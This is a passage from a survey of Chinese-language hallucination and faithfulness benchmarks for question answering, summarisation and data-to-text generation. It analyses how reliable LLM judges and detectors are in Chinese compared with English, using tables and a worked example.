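ANAH has more detailed labels than CiteCheck and covers both Chinese and English. Its developers chose well-known people, events, places and things, found articles about them in Wikipedia, Baidu Baike (a Chinese online encyclopedia) and Britannica, and generated questions that the articles can answer. GPT-3.5 answered each question with the article provided, and an early version of InternLM-7B, a Chinese open-weight model, answered without it.

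GPT-4 drafted a label for every sentence, and people checked and corrected it. A sentence can agree with the article, contradict it, be unverifiable from it, or contain no factual claim. The annotator also records the relevant passage for sentences that agree with or contradict the article, and a correction for hallucinations. In an English example about the mathematician Omar Khayyam, one sentence gives the wrong title for one of his books (a contradiction), and another credits him with work on the decimal system, which the article doesn't mention (unverifiable).

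The Chinese part has 1,772 answers on 324 topics, and the English part has 2,626 answers on 476 topics. These are the shares of sentences that either contradict the article or are unverifiable from it:

| Generator | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, with the article | 8.8% | 24.1% |
| InternLM-7B, without the article | 57.0% | 63.9% |

With the article supplied, GPT-3.5's hallucination rate was almost three times as high in Chinese as in English. InternLM's rates in the two languages were much closer. The GPT-3.5 comparison is useful because the model, task and labelling procedure were the same in both languages, and the gap is too large to be sampling error.

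However, ANAH uses different topics and articles in each language, so it isn't a paired test. About two-thirds of the Chinese errors are sentences labelled unverifiable, and that label depends on how thoroughly someone searched the article. GPT-3.5 was also much weaker in Chinese than current models are. The figures are good evidence that an English hallucination rate from 2023 could badly understate the Chinese one, but they don't show how large the gap is today.

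The two rows don't isolate the benefit of supplying a document, because the generator also changes. InternLM-7B might have made more errors than GPT-3.5 even with the article. Because InternLM-7B never saw the article, its labels show only whether its answers from memory match an encyclopedia, not whether they are faithful to a supplied text.

ANAH also reports that errors accumulate within an answer. In Chinese, 52.5% of sentences that came after a hallucination also contained one, compared with 17.2% of sentences with no earlier hallucination. The English figures are 58.5% and 14.6%. But if these figures pool both generators, some of the difference would appear even without accumulation. InternLM's answers have many errors throughout and GPT-3.5's have few, so an early error makes it more likely that InternLM wrote the answer.

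GPT-4's draft labels matched the final human labels on the type of hallucination in 87% of cases. A smaller model trained on ANAH reached 81%, ahead of GPT-3.5 and the open models tested. The 87% probably overstates GPT-4's accuracy, because the annotators started from its drafts and may have missed some of its mistakes.

### Documents used only to write the questions

Zhang and colleagues built C-FAITH from 1,399 entries in Chinese Wikipedia, Baidu Baike and Sogou Baike. Agents based on Qwen2-72B extracted facts from the entries, then wrote questions, correct answers and plausible wrong answers, and other agents checked the results. The benchmark has 16,713 open questions, 10,563 multiple-choice questions and 33,426 true-or-false questions. In samples of 300, human annotators judged about 99% of both the correct and the wrong answers to be properly labelled.

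C-FAITH is best treated as a test of factuality, because the 16 tested models probably didn't see the documents. Zhang and colleagues don't say that the models saw them, and they attribute some errors to faulty memory of times and places. The grader, GPT-4o, checked the open answers against the correct answer alone. When GPT-4o was itself tested, it got 25% of the open questions wrong, which would be surprisingly poor for short factual questions with the source text in the prompt.

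Each open question has a label for the type of error it is designed to provoke. Models did worst on two types, with these average error rates across the 16 models:

- Times and places: 56%
- Named entities, such as people, books and events: 53%
- Attributes, such as what an object does or is made of: 26%

Zhang and colleagues suggest that questions about dates and names have a single right answer, so any deviation counts as an error, and that models tend to confuse similar entities. The labels describe the questions, not the answers, so their totals aren't counts of the errors models made. For two other types, false comparisons between entities and invented references, the percentages imply only about 30 questions each, too few for a reliable ranking.

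The published results also contain a mistake. One table gives GPT-3.5 a hallucination rate of 45.69% on open questions, and another gives 54.31%. For Qwen2.5-14B, the figures are 58.06% and 41.94%. Each model's two figures add up to 100%, so the first table evidently lists accuracy for these two models and the hallucination rate for the rest. Ranking models by the first table's open-question column would wrongly place Qwen2.5-14B below GPT-3.5.

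C-FAITH's true-or-false results are relevant to judges because the model must decide whether a proposed answer to a question is right. Most models accepted wrong answers more often than they rejected correct ones, much as the prompted judges did on CiteCheck, although in C-FAITH the models had to rely on memory.

Turning C-FAITH into a grounded test would be fairly simple, since the documents already exist. Researchers could put the relevant entry in the prompt, ask the same open questions and check the answers against the entry. Comparing the scores with the original ones would show how much of each model's error rate comes from missing knowledge.

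### Specialist and recent tests

Chinese retrieval benchmarks also exist for finance (OmniEval), legal consultation (LexRAG) and university admissions (DomainRAG). As with CRUD-RAG, whether their scores reflect faithfulness depends on what the answers are compared with.

The medical benchmark *MHB* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) would need to be translated before it could serve as a Chinese test. *MHB* recruited 60 doctors from leading Chinese hospitals to review the benchmark, but its printed examples are in English. Its material comes from HealthBench, an international set of medical conversations, and PMC-Patients, a collection of published case reports.

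Its design is still worth copying. In the case-report half, the model reads a report and answers a question with a false premise. One question asks how a tumour's "CRHI" should guide treatment, although no such index exists. A good answer has to reject the premise. Neither CRUD-RAG nor Chinese SimpleQA deliberately tests whether a model does this.

A judge model marks each answer against a list of criteria, and the hallucination rate is the share of criteria that the answers fail. On the case reports, the rate ranged from 32.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 62.4% for Qwen3-235B. Some criteria require the answer to discuss a relevant topic, such as kidney function, so incomplete answers also raise the rate. DeepSeek-R1 was both the judge and one of the tested models, so the marking could have been biased in its favour.

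Two other 2026 tests use Chinese documents. One is Kang and colleagues' X-RAMDocs-ZHEN, the test with conflicting Chinese and English evidence. The other, *CHaystack* (2026), covers visual question answering, in which a system has to find the right document in a large collection and answer from an image of it. Its developers found only two earlier Chinese benchmarks of this kind, one based mainly on web pages and the other on newspapers and magazines. A model can misread a character in the image and then accurately report what it misread, so a faithfulness score would need to separate reading errors from unsupported claims.

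## Which benchmarks test Chinese summaries and descriptions of data?

Chinese summarisation data is plentiful, but most of it pairs each text with a reference summary and doesn't label unsupported content. A few datasets have human labels, though in some of them the labels cover only summaries written by people. There appears to be no native Chinese data-to-text dataset with hallucination labels.

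### Reference summaries without labels

Bi'anBench, a bilingual set for testing hallucination checkers, has 2,421 Chinese summaries. Of these, 996 come from CSDS, a set of customer-service conversations; 949 from the news in CRUD-RAG; and 476 from the legal benchmark LawBench. None came with hallucination labels, so Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Bi'an*, had GPT-4o alter about half of them, making at most two changes to each. They labelled the rest as faithful, which is correct only if those summaries agree with their sources.

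For *CSDS*, Lin, Ma and colleagues (2021) hired 44 students to summarise 10,701 conversations between an online retailer's agents and its customers, sellers or couriers. Each conversation has an overall summary and separate summaries of the user's side and the agent's side. The students also recorded which utterances contain the key information, so anyone who later labels a model's summary would know where to look for the evidence.

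Lin and colleagues had volunteers rate model summaries for informativeness, redundancy and fluency, but not for faithfulness. The closest measure was the share of questions and answers that matched each other, which ranged from 57% to 73% across four models. A mismatch could mean the summary misreports what the agent answered, or only that it is badly organised, so the share of mismatches isn't a hallucination rate.

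CSDS is also a poor test of numerical errors. Its conversations come from an older corpus whose makers replaced all numbers with a placeholder to protect privacy, so a model can't, for example, misreport a refund of 30 yuan as 300.

In CRUD-RAG, GPT-4 wrote the reference summaries. It first produced a news event and its summary, and Lyu and colleagues then searched the web for ten related reports for the model being tested to draw on. Because the summary was written before the reports were found, the reports may not support every detail in it.

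### Labels on summaries that people wrote

*CNewSum* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) contains 304,307 Chinese news articles with reference summaries by professional editors. For the 14,355 articles in the test set, annotators judged whether the article contains the summary's information and whether a reader could easily infer that information from the article.

For 91.08% of the summaries, the answer to both was yes. Another 4.11% needed a simple inference, such as summarising "2005–2015" as "ten years". The remaining summaries, about 4.8%, relied on outside knowledge. For example, an editor might write "yesterday" based on the publication date, describe a photograph that isn't in the text, or replace a politician's name with the office they held.

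These labels show that nearly one reference in twenty would fail a strict faithfulness test, though they don't measure how often models hallucinate. The true share of failing references may be higher. In one example, an article about a rare heron gives the surviving population as 1000余只 (a little over 1,000), and the summary gives it as 1000只 (1,000). The annotators marked the summary as fully supported, but a strict reader might count the missing 余 as an error.

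### Human ratings of model summaries

The reference summaries in XL-Sum, a collection of BBC articles in 45 languages, are far less reliable. Each is the article's opening sentence, which often contains facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. In *Multilingual Summarization with Factual Consistency Evaluation* (usually called mFACE), Aharoni, Narayan and colleagues (2022) had native speakers check 100 articles per language. Three raters judged whether the article supported everything in a summary, both for the BBC references and for the output of six versions of the multilingual model mT5.

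The versions differed mainly in their training data. One approach used all the BBC summaries. Another used only those that passed an entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another. These are the shares of summaries that the raters found fully supported, in per cent:

| Source of the summary | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC reference | 30 | 31 | 33 |
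| mT5 trained on all summaries | 38 | 47 | 46 |
| mT5 trained on filtered summaries | 52 | 62 | 53 |

(The second row is the version with the best ROUGE score, and the third is the one with the best entailment score.)

About two-thirds of the Chinese references contained unsupported content, so a benchmark that treated them as correct answers would reward hallucination. The models were more faithful than the text they were trained on, and filtering seems to have helped.

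All six versions of mT5 scored higher in Chinese, in both scripts, than in English. This is some evidence that Chinese summaries aren't always less faithful. But each figure has a margin of error of about ten points, and the six versions share their articles and raters, so they aren't six independent tests. The articles differ between languages, and the models are four years old.

Human raters found almost no difference between the English and Chinese references in the test sample, but the entailment model accepted 60% of the English training summaries and 51% of the Chinese ones. Someone relying only on the model would have concluded that the English data was cleaner.

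The ratings also suggest that people judge whether a summary is supported by its source more consistently than they judge its overall quality. The simplified and traditional training sets are nearly the same size (37,362 and 37,373 examples), so they probably consist largely of the same articles in different scripts. Yet raters judged 19% of the simplified references and 32% of the traditional ones to be good summaries overall. For the six models, the gap was between 9 and 21 points. The models' ratings for support differed by no more than 9 points and didn't consistently favour either script.

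A single label for a whole summary can also hide errors. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) compared human labels from four widely used faithfulness benchmarks with sentence-by-sentence verdicts from five language models. Under the usual rule, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. The human labels were closer to the average of the sentence verdicts than to the result of that rule, so people seem to accept summaries that are mostly right. A manual review confirmed that many summaries labelled faithful contained errors. BBC-style summaries are often a single sentence, so there is little to average, but the problem could be serious for longer summaries.

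Labeling each sentence reduces this risk. MSumBench, from *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), has sentence-level labels for 1,050 Chinese summaries by seven models, although the source documents are translations.

### Summaries of long novels

*LongNovel* (2026) uses much longer native texts. It tests whether checkers can find errors in summaries of passages from novels, where each passage is about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens long. The Chinese passages come from 29 books, including Hao Jingfang's *Folding Beijing*, and the English ones come from BookSum, an existing collection. Of the 600 test summaries, 304 are Chinese.

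The faithful summaries are mostly human ones. Sixteen annotators with a background in Chinese language and literature summarised the Chinese books chapter by chapter, and Gemini 3 Pro condensed the results into one summary per passage. The unfaithful summaries have two origins:

- Language models rewrote human summaries to insert errors of eight types, such as a wrong relationship between characters or a false cause.
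- GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and GLM-4-9B wrote their own summaries. Two other models scored these for consistency with the source, and a third made the final decision.

The published counts imply that 156 of the 300 unfaithful summaries have inserted errors and the other 144 have errors a model made without being told to. That is a better mix than in Bi'anBench, where all the errors in Chinese summaries are deliberate.

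The labels are less reliable than the phrase "human-revised test set" suggests. Two people validated 204 of the 600 summaries, and the other labels seem to come from the models' verdicts or from what the models were told to insert. The two reviewers agreed closely (0.902, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they saw each unfaithful summary next to a faithful one, which makes errors easier to spot. The scoring is also lenient. Summaries get 0 to 5 points for consistency, and 3 or more counts as faithful, so a model's summary with a small error can pass.

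On the longest passages, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest balanced accuracy of the single models, at 83%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on faithful summaries and its accuracy on unfaithful ones. GPT-5.2 reached 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 67%. There are only 100 summaries of this length, so the gap between DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.2 could be chance. The results combine both languages, so they can't show whether errors are harder to find in Chinese.

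GPT-5.2 correctly identified 83% of wrong numbers but only 36% of errors in the order of events. When a summary gets the order wrong, every event in it may still occur in the book, so a checker has to compare distant chapters to find the error. A test based mainly on altered names and figures would miss this weakness.

Fine-tuning on LongNovel's training set raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy on the shortest passages from 57% to 77%. Almost all of the gain came from the examples with inserted errors, since training without them gave only 58%. But the test set contains errors inserted in the same way, so the model may partly have learned to recognise the insertions.

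### Headlines

*Multilingual Fine-Grained News Headline Hallucination Detection* (2024) covers headlines, which are very short summaries, but has no Chinese data. People with journalism degrees labelled its 11,469 pairs of articles and machine-written headlines, which are in English, Spanish, German, French and Portuguese.

Its error types would still be useful in a Chinese version. They cover headlines that add information, get numbers wrong, present an opinion or rumour as fact, or change the article's emphasis by leaving out something important. The task was hard even for trained journalists. In the first round, two annotators agreed on 74.3% of the pairs when labelling them as supported, contradicted or neither.

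### The missing data-to-text test

Bi'anBench has no Chinese data-to-text items. Its 1,600 English ones consist of 1,100 from WebNLG, a corpus of database facts written out as sentences, and 500 from RAGTruth's business records. The closest Chinese equivalent with hallucination labels is the machine translation of RAGTruth.

Some Chinese corpora exist for training data-to-text models. *CATS* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2023) compares ten data-to-text corpora, two of them Chinese. One is AdvertiseGen, which has about 115,000 training examples that pair a product's attributes with advertising text from an online shop. The other is the paper's own corpus, also called CATS, which has 43,369 examples. The weather corpus in the comparison is English, and no Chinese corpus of weather or financial reports appears to have hallucination labels.

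AdvertiseGen would be a risky standard for faithfulness. Nobody wrote its texts from the attribute lists, so an advertisement may well mention a lining or a discount that the list doesn't contain. Advertisements are also full of opinions, and a record of fabric and colour neither supports nor contradicts a phrase such as 显瘦 (makes you look slim). Jiang and colleagues left creative writing out of Bi'anBench because subjective content can't be checked against a source, and advertising has the same problem.

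CATS is more promising. Each example has a database query, the table it returns and a description based on both. The query matters because a table often doesn't show what was asked. If a query selects the three cheapest phones in a shop and returns only their names, a description that calls them the three most expensive is unfaithful even though every name is correct. Twenty annotators wrote the descriptions, with instructions to cover everything in the table and stay consistent with the query, and four others reviewed them.

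The descriptions in CATS are references, not labelled model output. Li and colleagues also discarded queries that returned nothing, so CATS can't be used to test whether a model invents an answer when the database has none.

### A worked example

Here is a record for an imaginary restaurant:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| 店名 (name) | 江南小馆 (Jiangnan Bistro) |
| 菜系 (cuisine) | 本帮菜 (Shanghainese) |
| 人均消费 (average spend per person) | 85元 (85 yuan) |
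| 打烊时间 (closing time) | 21:30 |
| 外卖 (takeaway) | 无 (no) |
| 停车位 (parking) | (empty) |

Suppose a model describes it like this:

江南小馆主营本帮菜，人均消费58元，设有包间，不提供外卖，也没有停车位，晚上九点半打烊。
(Jiangnan Bistro mainly serves Shanghainese food and costs an average of 58 yuan per person. It has private rooms, offers no takeaway, has no parking and closes at half past nine in the evening.)

The name and cuisine are right. The other claims compare with the record as follows:

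| Claim | Record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 人均消费58元 (58 yuan per person) | 85元 | Wrong number |
| 设有包间 (has private rooms) | No such field | Invented attribute |
| 不提供外卖 (no takeaway) | 无 | Supported |
| 没有停车位 (no parking) | Empty | Missing value read as "no" |
| 晚上九点半打烊 (closes at 9:30 p.m.) | 21:30 | Supported |

Under RAGTruth's strict rule, the description has three hallucinations, but only the price contradicts the record. If the model had written 85元, the description would pass a test that counts only contradictions.

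Simple automatic measures would also handle this example poorly. *Towards Faithfulness in Open Domain Table-to-text Generation from an Entity-centric View* (2021) proposes two such measures, the share of the table's records that the text covers and the share of entities in the text that don't come from the table. Both agreed strongly with human judgements in the paper's experiments.

The description does well on the first measure because it correctly conveys four of the five fields that have a value. A basic version of the second measure, which checks whether each item in the description appears in the record, would catch 58元 and 包间. It would miss the parking error because 停车位 does appear in the record, as the name of an empty field. If it compared only characters, it would also reject 九点半, which is correct.

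### What a native test would need

A native test should start from records that Chinese businesses use. These should include both empty fields and explicit "no" values, to check whether a model confuses the two. They should also include amounts in 万 (ten thousand), such as monthly sales of 1.2万. Some of this material could come from CATS tables and from new queries that return no result.

Several current models would then have to describe the same records without being told to make mistakes. To compare the results with English, the same models would also have to describe English records gathered by the same procedure. Translating the Chinese records instead would reintroduce the problems that affect the Chinese RAGTruth.

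At least two native speakers should label each claim separately, because Zhang and colleagues found a tendency to forgive isolated errors. Wrong values, invented attributes and misread empty fields need different tags, as in RAGTruth. The annotators would also need a rule for promotional phrases such as 口味绝佳 (tastes superb), which models are likely to add to restaurant descriptions.

The hallucination rate should appear alongside a measure of coverage. A model that wrote only 江南小馆主营本帮菜 (Jiangnan Bistro mainly serves Shanghainese food) would never get a price wrong, but its description would be of little use.

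A test with 300 records would be large enough to detect a difference as big as the one between Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B in RAGTruth's English summaries. With six models, annotators would label 1,800 descriptions, and each model's hallucination rate would have a margin of error of at most about six points. Separating models only two or three points apart would take several times as many records.

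## How reliable are automatic judges on Chinese text?

Most hallucination scores for Chinese text come from a judge or a detector, and its mistakes affect those scores. Anyone ranking generators therefore first needs to know its error rate. Judges seem to spot deliberately inserted errors about as well in Chinese as in English. They agree less with human labels in Chinese, but the design of the tests may explain part of that gap.

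A short calculation shows which mistakes matter most. Suppose that a share p of a generator's outputs contain a hallucination. The judge catches a share r of those (its recall) and wrongly flags a share f of the faithful outputs. The measured hallucination rate is then

m = p × r + (1 − p) × f

If r is 90% and f is 10%, a generator that hallucinates in 10% of its outputs gets a measured rate of 18%, and one that hallucinates in 15% gets 22%. Both figures are too high, but the order is right. But if the first generator paraphrases heavily and the judge wrongly flags 16% of its faithful outputs, its measured rate rises to 23% and it ranks behind the second. A judge's mistakes can therefore change the ranking when they affect some generators more than others. A judge that raises more false alarms in Chinese than in English will also make a generator that is equally faithful in both languages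 look worse in Chinese.

### Bi'anBench

The largest test of judges in both languages is Bi'anBench, from Jiang and colleagues. It has 22,992 cases, each labelled as faithful or hallucinated:

| Part | Cases | Hallucinated | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13,301 | 6,524 | Question answering, summarisation, data-to-text, translation |
| Chinese | 7,757 | 4,000 | Question answering, summarisation, translation |
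| Counterfactual (both languages) | 1,934 | 982 | Question answering from sources with false facts |

GPT-4o made all the hallucinated Chinese cases in the same way as the altered summaries, by changing one or two details of a correct output. One of the altered answers is about the 2023 wildfires in Hawaii:

夏威夷州毛伊县的野火导致95人遇难，超过2100栋建筑被损毁。
(The wildfires in Maui County, Hawaii, killed 95 people and damaged or destroyed more than 2,100 buildings.)

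The source gives 99 deaths and more than 2,200 buildings, so a judge can catch the error by comparing numbers. Jiang and colleagues describe no human check of the altered answers. If GPT-4o made a harmless change, a judge that rightly accepted the answer would lose a point.

The table shows the average accuracy across the subsets, in per cent, of the nine judges tested on both the English and the Chinese parts. The middle column averages only the five English subsets in which GPT-4o altered the answers in the same way.

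| Judge | English (rank) | English, GPT-4o's alterations only | Chinese (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.8 (1) | 87.5 | 90.7 (1) |
| Bi'an-14B | 83.4 (2) | 88.3 | 90.1 (2) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.3 (3) | 87.7 | 88.5 (3) |
| Qwen2-72B | 80.5 (4) | 85.5 | 84.2 (7) |
| Bi'an-7B | 80.2 (5) | 85.7 | 87.7 (4) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.8 (6) | 84.4 | 86.1 (5) |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.9 (7) | 82.0 | 84.8 (6) |
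| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3 (8) | 77.8 | 78.4 (8) |
| Qwen2-7B | 64.9 (9) | 70.6 | 70.3 (9) |

All nine judges score higher overall in Chinese than in English, but this doesn't show that Chinese is easier to judge. All nine Chinese subsets contain alterations made by GPT-4o, while only five of the fourteen English ones do. The other nine English subsets came with their own labels and include harder material, such as the natural errors in RAGTruth. On the five comparable English subsets, the judges average 83.3%, against 84.5% in Chinese, which reduces the gap from 5.9 points to 1.2. In this comparison, both Qwen2 models do slightly worse in Chinese.

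Even that comparison is loose, because the sources and tasks differ. For instance, none of the five English subsets contains summaries, and a quarter of the Chinese cases are translations, at least some of them from English.

Scores also vary widely between Chinese datasets, which the averages don't show. GPT-4o scored 95.2% on reading questions about legal texts but 81.9% on WebCPM, a set of long answers to open questions, where one or two changed details are easier to miss. Qwen2-7B scored 41.9% on WebCPM, which is worse than guessing. Results on other long Chinese answers are likely to be closer to the WebCPM figures than to the average.

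If only 9% of outputs were unsupported, as in the CiteCheck data, about half of GPT-4o's flags on Chinese text would be false alarms, assuming its mistakes were spread evenly over faithful and hallucinated cases.

### The order of the judges

The judges on Bi'anBench rank similarly in English and Chinese. Qwen2-72B falls from fourth place to seventh, the three judges below it each move up one, and the other five keep their places. The squared rank differences sum to 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12, so Spearman's rho is 1 − (6 × 12)/(9 × 80) = 0.90. Of the 36 pairs of judges, 33 keep their order, so Kendall's tau is (33 − 3)/36 = 0.83. With only the five comparable English subsets, tau is 0.78.

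This is good evidence that the ranking of similar judges carries over from English to Chinese, at least for inserted errors. But seven of the nine judges are Qwen models or were trained from them, and they range from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Within one family, larger models tend to be better in any language, which raises the correlation.

The choice of judges probably also raised the agreement between the English and Chinese rankings. Jiang and colleagues left Meta's original Llama models out of the Chinese part because they support Chinese poorly, and instead tested versions of Llama 3 with extra Chinese training. If added to the nine judges, Llama 3.1 70B would rank fifth of ten in English, and the Chinese version of Llama 3 70B would rank ninth of ten in Chinese. These are different models, so they can't be included in the calculation, but the two rankings would probably agree less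 with a more varied group of judges.

Jiang and colleagues trained two small judges, the Bi'an models, for the task. They first had GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B judge 6,249 examples, then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on the correct verdicts and the reasoning given for them. A second round of training used 1,713 pairs of a right and a wrong verdict on the same example. The resulting 14B judge beat Qwen2.5-72B, which has five times as many parameters, in Chinese.

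Part of that success comes from overlap between the training and test sources. Four of the nine Chinese subsets draw on the same datasets as the training examples, though not on the same items. Bi'an-14B outscored Qwen2.5-14B, which lacked this training, by an average of 6.4 points on those four and 2.2 points on the other five. A team using the judge on its own documents should expect a gain closer to 2.2 points.

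### Judges that know better than the source

The sources in Bi'anBench's counterfactual part are deliberately false. To build the Chinese cases, GPT-4o invented a wrong answer to a question, wrote evidence for it and expanded the evidence into a passage of at least 300 characters. A judge should then accept the invented answer and reject the true one. These are the judges' accuracies in per cent:

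| Judge | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Bi'an-7B | 94.1 | 95.1 |
| Bi'an-14B | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.2 | 87.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.8 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.8 | 80.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 91.7 | 94.6 |
| GPT-4o | 89.3 | 93.9 |

Here the judges' English ranking barely predicts their Chinese ranking (tau = 0.14, rho = 0.11). The English scores are close together, so some of the reshuffling is due to chance, and the English and Chinese questions come from different datasets. Even so, Qwen2.5-14B's 11-point drop is too large to be chance. The main results may be a poor guide to how a judge handles sources that contain mistakes.

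GPT-4o came last in English, behind much smaller models. Jiang and colleagues suspect that a large model's own knowledge interferes with its judgments. One Chinese passage places the writer Han Yu in the Song dynasty, although he lived under the Tang. If the question is which dynasty he belonged to, the answer 宋 (Song) is faithful to the passage. GPT-4o rejected that answer, reasoning that the passage mentions 长庆 (Changqing), a Tang reign period, and so must place Han Yu in the Tang.

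The case is debatable because the false passage GPT-4o wrote also gives Han Yu's real dates, 768 to 824, more than a century before the Song dynasty began. An English example is also debatable. Its passage says that Iași "has served as the capital of Romania" over the centuries, and GPT-4o responded that this doesn't make it the capital now.

Jiang and colleagues reviewed 57 of GPT-4o's errors and linked 25 of them (44%) to interference from the model's own knowledge. These were probably all of its errors on the 934 Chinese cases, since its 93.9% accuracy implies about 57. If so, interference caused errors in fewer than 3% of its Chinese verdicts, even though the sources were designed to provoke it.

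### Agreement with human labels

Inserted errors leave open how judges handle the mistakes that models make on their own. MSumBench, introduced in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, has human labels on model summaries of the same documents in English and Chinese. Four judges scored the faithfulness of each summary, and the study compared their scores with the human ones. The measure is Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together:

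| Judge | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.55 | 0.41 |

All four judges agree with people less on Chinese text than on English text, and Llama's agreement drops the most. The judges rank in the same order in both languages, except that GPT-4o and Claude swap places. That swap means little because their scores are nearly equal in both languages. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.67, but with only four judges this is weak evidence for or against the English ranking carrying over to Chinese.

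The labels could explain part of the fall. GPT-4o translated the Chinese summaries into English, native Chinese speakers checked the translations, and crowdworkers labelled only the English versions. If a translation removed an error, a judge that found it in the Chinese text would disagree with the human label. The crowdworkers agreed with each other slightly more on the translated summaries (0.61) than on those written in English (0.55), but people reading the same translation would all miss an error it had removed.

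A breakdown by document type suggests another cause. The next table gives the average correlations for two pairs of judges, with English before the arrow and Chinese after it. The last column gives the faithfulness score of mT5, by far the weakest generator.

| Documents | GPT-4o and Claude | Llama and Qwen | mT5's faithfulness, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.72 → 0.39 | 0.68 → 0.37 | 22 → 68 |
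| Government reports | 0.85 → 0.57 | 0.65 → 0.54 | 2 → 32 |
| Interviews | 0.78 → 0.66 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0 → 18 |
| Meetings | 0.58 → 0.52 | 0.57 → 0.44 | 4 → 14 |
| Medical literature | 0.64 → 0.64 | 0.54 → 0.52 | 12 → 18 |
| Bookings | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.63 → 0.66 | 34 → 2 |

(The published English breakdown for GPT-4o alone almost exactly repeats its scores for conciseness, evidently by mistake, so averages over two judges are a safer guide.)

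News accounts for nearly half of the total fall for both pairs. The last column suggests that this is because the Chinese news summaries differed less in quality, rather than because Chinese news is especially hard to judge. Correlations tend to be high when outputs differ greatly in quality. In English news, most of mT5's summaries were unfaithful and the other generators scored between 86% and 96%, so a judge could do well just by recognising mT5's failures. In Chinese news, mT5 did much better, which left fewer obvious failures to find. In bookings the reverse happened, and the correlations rose.

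Across the six types of document, the more mT5 improved from English to Chinese, the more the correlation fell. This holds without exception for GPT-4o and Claude, and nearly so for Llama and Qwen. Six types are too few to prove the explanation, but the fall in the overall figures may well have more to do with one bad generator, mT5, than with the Chinese language. Recalculating the correlations without mT5 could test this.

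A judge's reliability can also depend on the prompt. The breakdown uses FineSurE, a prompting method that checks summaries sentence by sentence. With another method, G-Eval, the average Chinese correlation for GPT-4o and Claude was 0.47 instead of 0.59, a drop as large as the one from English to Chinese. For Llama and Qwen, the two methods were about equal. A ranking of judges therefore applies to particular combinations of model and prompt.

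The judges' errors were also somewhat uneven across generators, which can change how the generators rank. Claude scored its own summaries more generously than the other judges did, and Llama scored its own more harshly. Using several judges from different developers and excluding each one's verdicts on its own summaries would reduce this problem.

The judges are imperfect, but they match human faithfulness labels far better than word-overlap scores do. GPT-4o's correlation with those labels ranged from 0.42 to 0.70 across six types of Chinese document, while ROUGE-1's ranged from −0.09 to 0.16 on five of them.

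### Finding the exact words

Marking the unsupported words in an answer is harder than judging the whole answer. Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 contest in 14 languages, tested this marking on answers that models had written without a supplied document, so it measures factuality, and contestants had to find their own evidence. *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vazquez, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) reports that the contest drew 2,618 submissions from 43 teams and that annotators often disagreed about which words to mark.

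The team with the best average rank did worst in Chinese. Huang, He and colleagues (2025), in *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, describe a system that searches the web for evidence, prompts a language model to pick out the unsupported text, and matches that text to the answer. It came first or second for span overlap in 11 of the 14 languages but ninth in Chinese. With the same basic prompt, each model they tried had less overlap with the human labels in Chinese:

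| Judge | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The differences between the models are too small to rank them in either language. Huang and colleagues suggest that the Chinese data is complex and that the models lack the relevant knowledge in Chinese. Complex data can't be the whole reason, since eight teams did better on the same answers. Searching in English instead of Chinese made no difference to GPT-4o mini's overlap score.

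A low overlap score should also be compared with human performance. When members of the team labelled the English practice data themselves, their average overlap with the official labels was only 0.43, compared with 0.57 for their best system. They didn't have the official annotators' reference pages, so the comparison somewhat favours the system. Huang and colleagues give no human score for Chinese, so it is hard to say whether 0.46 is poor or close to what a person would achieve.

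PsiloQA, from Rykov and colleagues, does give the checker a Wikipedia passage, but GPT-4o assigned the labels. The table compares five checkers on span overlap and average precision, both in per cent. Average precision measures how well a checker ranks unsupported characters above supported ones.

| Checker | Overlap, English | Overlap, Chinese | Average precision, English | Average precision, Chinese |
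|---|---|---|---|---|
| mmBERT, trained on PsiloQA | 70.7 | 61.6 | 84.9 | 73.8 |
| ModernBERT, trained on PsiloQA | 68.2 | 57.0 | 81.6 | 66.8 |
| LettuceDetect, trained on English RAGTruth | 43.3 | 35.9 | 54.2 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, prompted with three examples | 40.0 | 42.8 | 63.2 | 77.2 |
| GPT-4o, checking one claim at a time | 25.8 | 25.2 | 62.4 | 58.7 |

The checkers' ranking carries over from English to Chinese better by overlap (tau = 0.80) than by average precision (tau = 0.60). Qwen2.5-32B is the only checker that improves in Chinese on both measures, and it rises from third place to first by average precision. With five checkers and only 300 Chinese answers, one such move has a large effect on tau.

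### Detectors trained in English

When LettuceDetect, an English detector, was used on Chinese text, its average precision dropped by 23 points, to 31.0%. Three simpler methods that used only the generator's confidence in each word, without the source text, scored between 49% and 53% on the same answers.

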